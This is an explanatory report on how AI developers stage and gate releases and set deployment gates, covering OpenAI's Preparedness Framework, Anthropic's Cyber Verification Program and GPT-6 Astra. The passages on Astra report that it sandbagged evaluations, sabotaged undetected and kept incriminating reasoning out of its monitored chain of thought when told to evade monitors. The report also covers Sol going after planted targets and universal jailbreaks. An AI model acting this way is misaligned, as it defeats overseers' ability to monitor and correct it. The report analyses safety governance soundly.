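| Who decides? | OpenAI | OpenAI on paper, with the government requesting the limit and commenting on partners |
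| What ends it? | OpenAI's judgement of the research, of any misuse and of the chance that others would copy the model | No published standard; more tests and meetings with officials came first |
| Who can check? | Anyone could download each version and read OpenAI's reports | Anyone could see the launch, but there was no standard to check it against |

OpenAI said publicly on the first day that it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company accepted a short preview as the quickest way to a broad release and wanted a repeatable process for later models.

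The point about defenders is the strongest part of this objection. The approved partners could use Sol to look for software flaws, while thousands of other organisations that attackers also target could not. But a broad launch would have given attackers the model on the same day. The thirteen-day delay was worthwhile if the partners used it to repair widely shared software, but pointless if they mostly used Sol for ordinary office work.

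The case for restricting Terra was weaker. OpenAI said it performed about as well as the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. But OpenAI also reported that all three new models made strong gains on a test of exploiting software flaws when given more time to reason, so the government may have had some reason to include Terra.

OpenAI accepted staged release in principle. Sol had not reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack by itself. Still, OpenAI wrote that such thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for "a phased release". It also wanted to learn during the preview whether its safeguards blocked too much legitimate work. OpenAI presented the same 13 days as both a concession to the government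 and its own precaution, and did not explain in the post whether it would have taken the precaution without being asked.

### When a preview is a stage

OpenAI called the same release a "limited preview" and a "phased release", Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) described a staggered rollout, and the summary of Constantin's article called it "gated access". All of these terms fitted what a customer could see on 26 June, when about twenty organisations had the model and nobody else did. The terms differ in what they imply about how likely everyone else was to get it later.

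A preview is a stage only if the company has said that another stage will follow. Otherwise it is gated access, even if the word "preview" suggests that it is temporary. The GPT-5.6 preview was a stage because OpenAI said it would extend access to users of ChatGPT, Codex and the API "in the coming weeks". This was a plan, not a guarantee, but customers could fairly have complained if the wider release had not happened by September.

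Growth in the number of users does not by itself make a release staged. Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview from roughly 50 organisations to 200 in June 2026, according to Mondaq, but a company outside the programme could not conclude from this that it would later get access. Similarly, a developer could give a model to the government for 30 days, then to its trusted partners, and never release it more widely, without violating Section 3 of the executive order.

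A release called a "preview" can still be open to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", and anyone with an account could use it.

A later release can make an earlier one look more planned than it was. When OpenAI released the small version of GPT-2 in February 2019, it promised only to discuss the model again after six months. In May, it published the next size and adopted staged release as its policy, which made the small version the first stage in retrospect.

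## Gated access: who may use which version

Under *gated access*, a developer approves each user of a model and does not promise to admit anyone else. A customer who fails vetting this year may fail again next year, while approved customers move on to newer models.

In 2022, the researcher Toby Shevlane introduced a related term, *structured access*. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises it as offering a model's capabilities through an interface the developer controls, so that the developer can enforce its terms, monitor use and revoke access. This works only while the developer keeps the weights.

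Structured access and gating can occur separately. ChatGPT offers structured access without a gate, since anyone can open an account but OpenAI controls the model and can close the account. Meta gated LLaMA without structured access when it chose which researchers received the weights but could not control what they did with their copies. The gated models described below combine the two, with the developer selecting the users and keeping the weights.

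### The parts of a gate

Gated access needs rules on who is eligible, how the developer checks their identity, what users may do with the model, what records the developer keeps, when it can revoke access and how users can challenge a decision. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out such rules for security professionals whose work Claude's safeguards would otherwise block. The programme has had three tiers since October 2026.

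| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Organisations only | Organisations only |
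| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, as Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Most defenders belong in the first tier. Specialized Access is for teams that attack systems such as power grids, with permission, to find their weaknesses, so running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company.

Some grounds for refusal are beyond an applicant's control. In the October version of the programme page, Anthropic listed an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share its access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A later version of the page omits this list, although nothing suggests that Anthropic stopped applying it.

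Individuals prove their identity with a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference.

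These checks show that a firm exists and does this kind of work, but they give little indication of how an individual employee will use the model. Anthropic therefore requires background checks and company-controlled devices in the two higher tiers, though it relies on the organisation to attest that these are in place.

Approved users may work on their own organisation's code and systems. They may also independently look for flaws in other organisations' software, for example under a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws. Work for clients needs separate approval. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

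Anthropic normally keeps records of what users do so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, the standard period is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But customers who were already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption inside the programme, so Anthropic would have much less to examine if it later suspected one of them of misuse.

The rules on removal and appeal favour Anthropic. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. An approved user whose legitimate work is still blocked can request a review through a form, according to an email from Anthropic (2026) that a third party posted online. Anthropic handles both requests, and the programme page mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company.

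### One model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can sell a model widely and still restrict access to its most dangerous abilities by offering two versions of it with different safeguards. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for approved users.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ mostly in their classifiers. At launch, Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to catch distillation attempts and requests about cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. Opus 4.8 took over in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

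The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, differ just as little on ordinary work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

Anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers can use abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for Mythos users, without applying for access. Restricting access to Mythos therefore protects those abilities only as well as Fable's classifiers do. This is one reason a jailbreak of Fable 5 could lead the government to restrict both models. Before the launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of request, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal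 jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch people who use them.

A company can avoid this weakness by giving the public a less capable model. From April to June, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while other customers used weaker Claude models. The disadvantage is that everyone else cannot use the stronger model even for harmless work.

Which safeguards are off in Mythos depends on the user. In June, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for some researchers while keeping the cyber ones, and did the reverse for its security partners. The Cyber Verification Program still changes only the cyber safeguards. A drug company and a security firm could therefore both have Mythos 5.2, with cyber work blocked for the drug company and biology and chemistry work blocked for the security firm. The programme also loosens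 the safeguards on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, whose ordinary versions anyone can buy.

### Anthropic's gate from April to November 2026

Anthropic first selected organisations for Mythos through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. Later it opened a public application process as well.

| Gated version | Who could use it | What approval gave them | What other customers had |
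|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | About 50 Glasswing organisations, then about 200 | The model itself | Weaker Claude models |
| Mythos 5, June | Glasswing organisations, with a few biologists to follow | Cyber safeguards lifted, or biology and chemistry safeguards for the biologists | Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5.1, September | A small set of vetted organisations; from October, security professionals could apply | Fewer cyber safeguards, or access to advanced biology | Fable 5.1, which could find software flaws but not write exploits for them |
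| Mythos 5.2, November | Security professionals and life scientists who pass verification | Fewer cyber safeguards according to tier, or fewer biology safeguards | Fable 5.2 |

The organisations that joined in June came from more than fifteen countries and from sectors such as energy, water and healthcare. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reports that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

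In August, Anthropic began letting customers on its Enterprise plan scan their code with Claude Mythos 5 without going through gated access. They use a product called Claude Security, which gives them a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they cannot give Mythos other instructions, such as to write an exploit. Anthropic set this limit because, as its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains, the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly.

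That lowers the risk without removing it, because an attacker can also use a list of flaws. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into their own repository. An attacker who did so would still have to write the exploit with another tool.

Biologists waited longer for access than security teams. Anthropic made some improvements to Fable 5's biology safeguards but conceded that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. In August, Anthropic still limited most biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, though it had enrolled the first participants in a new access programme. In September, the programme was open by invitation to selected American organisations, according to R&D World. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

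Anthropic also narrowed what the public version blocks. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 per cent fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because users were now allowed to look for software flaws. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November with about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fewer blocks could mean that the filter makes fewer mistakes or that it lets more dangerous requests through. The first explanation would be correct if the safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic says, but the drop in blocks alone doesn't prove it.

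The public version, Fable 5.2, is more useful for security work than some coverage suggests. Goel writes in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that it blocks most cybersecurity tasks, while Help Net Security describes a narrower block on high-risk work such as break-in tests and writing exploits. The narrower description fits Anthropic's guidance, which lets anyone use its public models to review code, repair known flaws and sort through security alerts.

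### OpenAI and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations before Anthropic had a formal application process for Mythos. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI gave approved users a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. They could use it to look for bugs, study malware and analyse how attacks worked, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

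By November, OpenAI had an access tier called Daybreak Red for more dangerous work, such as authorised break-in tests and writing exploits. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in that tier, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reports. Those customers had passed two gates, one for the tier and one for the new model. The other Daybreak Red customers received the older GPT-5.6 Cyber that day, and OpenAI said they would get GPT-6 Cyber over the coming weeks, which made this a staged release within a gated tier.

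| | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Which activity? | Direct use of the model with fewer cyber or biology safeguards | Use of the model for advanced security work |
| For whom? | Everyone outside the verification programmes, though Enterprise customers can get scan results | At first, everyone except selected Daybreak Red customers |
| How long? | No date | A few weeks for other Daybreak Red customers; no date for anyone else |
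| Who decides? | Anthropic, with the US government involved in Specialized Access | OpenAI |
| What ends it? | Approval, for one applicant; nothing stated for the public | OpenAI's planned expansion, for Daybreak Red; nothing stated for the public |
| Who can check? | Anyone can read the cyber criteria, and applicants learn their own result | Customers learn whether they have access |

OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, but only GPT-6 Cyber is limited to approved users. Any paying customer can use Astra. TecAdmin (2026) reports that OpenAI added tighter safeguards to Astra, which the company says restrict some legitimate security testing. Much as with Fable and Mythos, the public gets a very capable model with strong filters, and approved users get one suited to attacking systems. However, CNA describes GPT-6 Cyber as "built to find and exploit security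 flaws", which could mean that OpenAI trained it differently as well as loosening its filters.

OpenAI's separate program for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, offers a less restricted version of the company's services to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with it. Before approving an institution, OpenAI considers signs of good governance and safety, including the institution's biosafety and security controls.

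### Access to use a model and access to evaluate it

A security firm with gated access uses the model for its work, while an evaluator tests what the model could do in the wrong hands or whether it behaves badly when unsupervised. Evaluators may need versions that no customer can buy, and may need to inspect the model's internals, but they normally get access only for the length of the test.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three levels of access and matched each to a standard that the Code mentions.

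| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | "Black-box": evaluators put questions to it and read the answers, including from versions with the safeguards removed | "Grey-box": they can also train it further on their own data and see how likely it thought each possible word was | "White-box": they can also see and change the calculations inside it |
| Information | Basic facts about training and safeguards, and a summary of the company's own test results | Also the methods behind those tests | Also full test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
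| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

Deeper access helps evaluators find dangers they could miss by only asking a model questions, and more information or time can't always make up for shallow access. A model might refuse to help with a weapon even though it has the relevant knowledge, which further training can bring out. Evaluators who can only read a model's answers will also struggle to find a *backdoor* (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), even if the company gives them all its documents.

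But deeper access also gives evaluators more to leak or steal. They may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design from the word probabilities alone, and access to its internal calculations could help someone reconstruct some of the weights. The paper suggests reducing this risk by having evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

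At the time, companies were not fully meeting even the first level. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The paper found no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire, which will analyse models during training, may involve that level of access.

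The paper matches the levels to the Code using its own interpretation, and notes that others may read the Code differently. The levels still make companies' claims easier to compare, because "we gave evaluators early access" could mean four days of questions or two months of work on the model's internals.

### Whether selective access helps defenders

The main argument for a gate is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic wanted Glasswing's members to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who would never have qualified for access to the model. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun releasing fixes.

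SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* credits Anthropic's early selective access with giving defenders time to find and strengthen exposed systems. A head start may be worth less against biological threats, which are SecureBio's field. A company can send a software update to millions of computers in a day, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

The evidence that gating works is promising but incomplete, since much of it comes from the companies themselves and counts flaws found rather than attacks prevented. A flaw also stays dangerous until the people who run the software install the fix. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that each generation of Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many as its predecessor. Each stronger model seems to find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders may need a new head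 start with each one.

How long a gate should last is still an open question. Google gave cyber defenders a preview of Gemini 4 Carbon in late October and opened it to everyone on 10 November, according to TecAdmin. About two weeks may be enough to fix the worst flaws in widely used software, but hospitals and factories often take months to install updates. A gate without an end date gives them more time, at least until a rival releases an equally capable model without a gate.

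### Who gets left out

AI companies that gate access to a model also influence which security firms succeed, because a firm without access has to compete with firms that can find flaws it cannot. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also points out that selective access lets AI companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

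Anthropic has published its criteria for access, so a firm can now see what evidence it needs and apply without knowing anyone at the company. Somebody also has to choose who gets the model if not everyone can have it. But Anthropic has an interest in that choice because it sells its own security product, Claude Security, which has run on Mythos since August. In October, Anthropic was already working with selected partners, but other firms that wanted to sell similar products built on the model through the programme could only register their interest. Anthropic has since begun accepting applications for products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

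Small firms also find it harder to get access. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Anthropic can presumably examine an organisation's devices, staff checks and reputation, while a single person has few of these. Anthropic makes some effort to include smaller testing firms through the evidence it accepts from them, but this doesn't help a talented freelancer who needs to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

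Foreign organisations depend on two governments, their own and the American one. A hospital in Brazil is as exposed to an attack as one in Texas, but its country's laws may count against it, and the US government helps to review every application for Specialized Access. The US government can also cut off foreigners after approval, as the Fable 5 suspension showed. The companies can reply that a foreign government might force a local firm to hand over its access, and that Glasswing has members in many countries. Foreigners also benefit when approved users repair software that the whole world runs, though not in the same way if the flaw is in software that only their hospital uses.

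### When the vetting fails

Gated access can also let in the wrong person. An employee of an approved firm might misuse the model, or an outsider might steal that employee's login. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk from giving outside evaluators access to a model. Google funded the report, which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Three of the risks also apply directly to customer access: stolen credentials, accidental exposure, and access that persists after it should have ended. Customers are likely to be more numerous than evaluators and to have more staff.

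Anthropic's security rules address some of these risks. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires a login method that resists phishing. It also bans long-lived API keys, the codes that let a program use the model, so stolen keys of this kind will no longer work. In the two higher tiers, the limit on users reduces the number of logins that can be stolen. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within it.

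Defenders of gating can fairly say that an imperfect gate can still be useful. If it stops most criminals and the company catches some of the rest, attackers get less help than they would from an open release. Because the company keeps the weights, it can also cut off a user it suspects. But it cannot take back an exploit the user has already written, so how quickly the company discovers misuse matters a great deal.

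### A gate run by regulators

Many of these complaints are about who controls access. *MAIAM*, the proposal mentioned earlier, would take that job away from developers. It finds that letting developers assign their own systems to tiers is fast but unverified, and that having regulators set thresholds in law is authoritative but slow and crude. It recommends having an independent body certify each assignment. National AI safety institutes would do this in their own countries, and an international standards body would publish common criteria.

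The body would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four scales: capability, autonomy, the seriousness of the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier. A tutoring program might rate 1 for its purpose, but if it were as capable as a frontier model, it would go into the third tier, which only vetted organisations could use.

MAIAM does not discuss pairs such as Fable and Mythos, so it is unclear what would happen to them. If the body rated the weights, both would belong in the third tier and the public would lose access to Fable. If it rated each version together with its classifiers, Fable might qualify for wider access, but the body would then have to judge how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks.

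An independent body would have no security product to sell and could hear appeals, which would address much of the complaint about companies deciding who benefits. It would help foreign applicants less unless countries agreed to recognise each other's decisions. The paper acknowledges that the scheme needs coordination across borders, that restricting frontier models concentrates their abilities in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish weights regardless.

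Government involvement does not necessarily make gated access fairer. Anthropic already reviews applications for Specialized Access with American officials, so applicants must satisfy two authorities and have no published way to appeal either one's decision.

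## Deployment gates: conditions that must be met before the next step

A deployment gate holds back a model until someone has shown that the model meets a condition. Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber have a different kind of gate, which limits who can use them.

A deployment gate has four parts:

- The *trigger* brings the gate into play. It might be a test result, a planned launch or a request to start a training run.
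- The *evidence* is what the developer has to show before the model can move on.
- The *decider* is the person or body that judges the evidence.
- The *consequence of failure* is what happens to the model if the evidence falls short.

Companies sometimes promise to run a test without making the launch depend on the result. For example, a promise to test every new model for hacking ability before launch is a gate only if some results would stop the launch and someone has the authority to stop it.

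A deployment gate can come before training or internal use as well as before release. According to METR, companies' policies commonly include commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, so employees must wait for the result before they can use the model internally. In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move from there to customers.

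A company sets the condition for passing a gate in advance, so staff know what they will have to show. It usually orders a pause after something has gone wrong, and then works out what would end it. From the outside, a closed gate still looks much like a pause, because both delay the next step.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains one of the more detailed gates, with two levels for each of three kinds of capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one as opening unprecedented routes to it. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

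| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself make a biological threat from start to finish when connected to laboratory equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
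| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model needs them during development too. OpenAI decides whether a model may proceed in five steps:

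1. Staff run automated tests and compare the scores with marks set in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what it can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
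3. For a model that has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and suggests better ones or a more limited deployment.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review it, and the board can reverse it.

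The advisory group has no veto. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can accept a remaining risk that the group considers too high. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* advises readers to expect OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants, and doubts that objections from the group or the board would succeed. The framework's text cannot confirm or refute this prediction about how people will behave. Employees, unlike outsiders, have the right to request a summary of the group's recommendation, which gives them some chance of noticing if leadership overrules it.

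The evidence required is also open to interpretation. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. As the post points out, that standard would suit any dangerous ability at any level, so it gives little guidance about this one. The framework's suggested evidence that a model won't cause harm on its own includes attacks by testers and the record of earlier deployments. The post objects that a model trying to subvert its safeguards could misbehave so rarely that it never does so during a test. This matters more as models get better at recognising tests.

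For misuse by customers, OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument: that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. The third argument combines the two senses of "gated", because a model too dangerous to give to everyone may still pass the deployment gate if the company restricts it to approved users.

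The framework does not make fully clear what happens when a model reaches the Critical level. In all three areas, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt could end as soon as OpenAI had written the standard down. But the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that actually reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI would still be in breach if it wrote a good standard and ignored it. The April 2025 text contains no Critical standard, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

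In August 2026, when Astra may have been at that level, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together. It does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November, so the April 2025 text is probably still in force. Much of what OpenAI now requires of its most capable models is spread across blog posts, which makes it harder to tell lasting rules from descriptions of current practice.

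### Google DeepMind's framework and the EU Code of Practice

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. Its thresholds are called *critical capability levels*, and the company runs early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one. Once a model reaches a level, the company can release it externally only after an internal body approves its safety case. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the levels for AI research. OpenAI's framework requires only security controls for a model at the High level in that area.

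The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets the broadest gate of the three. Developers that sign it agree not to develop a model further, put it on the market or use it unless they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so, the developer must reduce them and assess the model again before proceeding. Depending on the danger, the developer might add safeguards, restrict or withhold the release, or recall a model already on the market.

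| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A High or Critical level | A critical capability level | Development, marketing or use of any model with systemic risk |
| Evidence | A Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | A safety case | An assessment against criteria the developer has set |
| Decider | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body | The developer, which reports to the Commission's AI Office |
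| Consequence of failure | No deployment; at the Critical level, a halt in development | No external deployment; for AI research abilities, no large-scale internal deployment either | No further step until the risks are acceptable |

The Code names development, marketing and use separately, so it avoids the question of whether "deployment" includes use by a company's own staff. Its weak point is the evidence, because each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two developers with different standards could follow the rule and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

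OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, has more complete criteria for some risks than for others. OpenAI sets three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, and the third has the same definition as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. It also sets three tiers for loss of control but calls most of them "exploratory". It has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release often deals with that danger better than testing beforehand. It may be right, since a propaganda campaign depends on what many users do over time, but that leaves little to examine at a gate before release.

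In the document, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. This is useful because, if one of those conditions arose after launch, the company would have grounds to reconsider its decision.

### GPT-6 Astra

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI treated this doubt as enough to trigger the gate. Proof took until 1 September, so waiting for it would have left Astra under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

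The framework called for a halt in development until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards, but OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet a new set of controls. The controls, listed in the same announcement, included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring of all work in which Astra acted as an agent.

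OpenAI could say that this satisfied the framework, because it had specified the safeguards and so had no reason to keep everything stopped. That defence works on the rule's literal wording but is weaker on its purpose. A standard written in advance is harder to tailor to what the company already wants, and OpenAI wrote this one while an important model was waiting for it. The announcement also listed kinds of control without specifying how strong each had to be.

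On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also built an attack that could run commands on a person's computer when they opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

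In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, so outsiders learned at the same time that Astra was at the Critical level and that it had passed the gate. OpenAI had been strengthening the safeguards for weeks, but nobody outside the company could examine the confirmed rating and object before OpenAI decided. The rollout began two days after the post.

The evidence was mostly encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers outside the model were meant to catch requests it did not refuse. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks like those that had preceded the Hugging Face break-in, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra went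 after them in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

But OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It had more control over its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that monitors read, and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

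OpenAI answered that these were adversarial tests, in which the model had been told to hide, and that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in its other evaluations. This is a fair point about how Astra tends to behave, but it doesn't fully remove the worry, because a model that was hiding would also do well in those evaluations. The finding weakens the evidence for the gate in general, since OpenAI relies on tests to show that a model behaves well and on monitors to catch it when it doesn't.

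OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The standard version refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing a demonstration attack to prove that a flaw is real, an example from eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the model for these tasks, and it planned to extend access to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

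The Critical rating therefore delayed some of OpenAI's own research for weeks and kept Astra's strongest cyber functions from the public. Development continued wherever the new controls were in place, and the model began to reach customers 27 days after the first warning. The longest-lasting restriction was on users, although a deployment gate is supposed to govern timing. OpenAI cleared the model for release by making gated access to its most dangerous abilities one of the safeguards.

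Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses. The monitors that watch for unauthorised behaviour could interrupt ordinary customers too. In ChatGPT, a user may be asked to review an action before the model continues, while a task running through the API stops.

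A model that meets its conditions ought to pass, so the release doesn't show that the gate was too weak. But an effective gate and one that would have let the model through regardless can produce the same events over the month. OpenAI's decision on 28 September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that it will stop a release, though it did not attribute that decision to a new capability level.

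### Safety cases before training

The rules for Critical models apply to development, but they take effect only once a model is dangerous or OpenAI forecasts that it will be. OpenAI proposed an earlier gate on the day it shelved GPT-6.1, while much of its frontier training was still paused. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

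Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI behaviour is hard to predict at each new level of ability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power difficult to match. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

The documentation would have to cover three layers of protection, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

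- *Alignment during training.* Staff and AI agents check the training data and repair tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour to suit them.
- *Containment.* The team secures both the sandbox and the systems that run it, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores tamper-proof records of what the agents did.
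- *Monitoring.* Monitors must catch the known kinds of misbehaviour, and staff have a fixed time to respond to urgent alerts. If nobody does, the run stops automatically.

A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer this report. The case then goes to several senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, any one of whom can veto the run.

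That is a stricter decision rule than the one for releasing a model, where the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. It is stricter because OpenAI has less evidence of a model's alignment during training, and because a mistake at that stage can carry over into later models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for instance to generate data or grade another model's answers, so that they can remove its influence.

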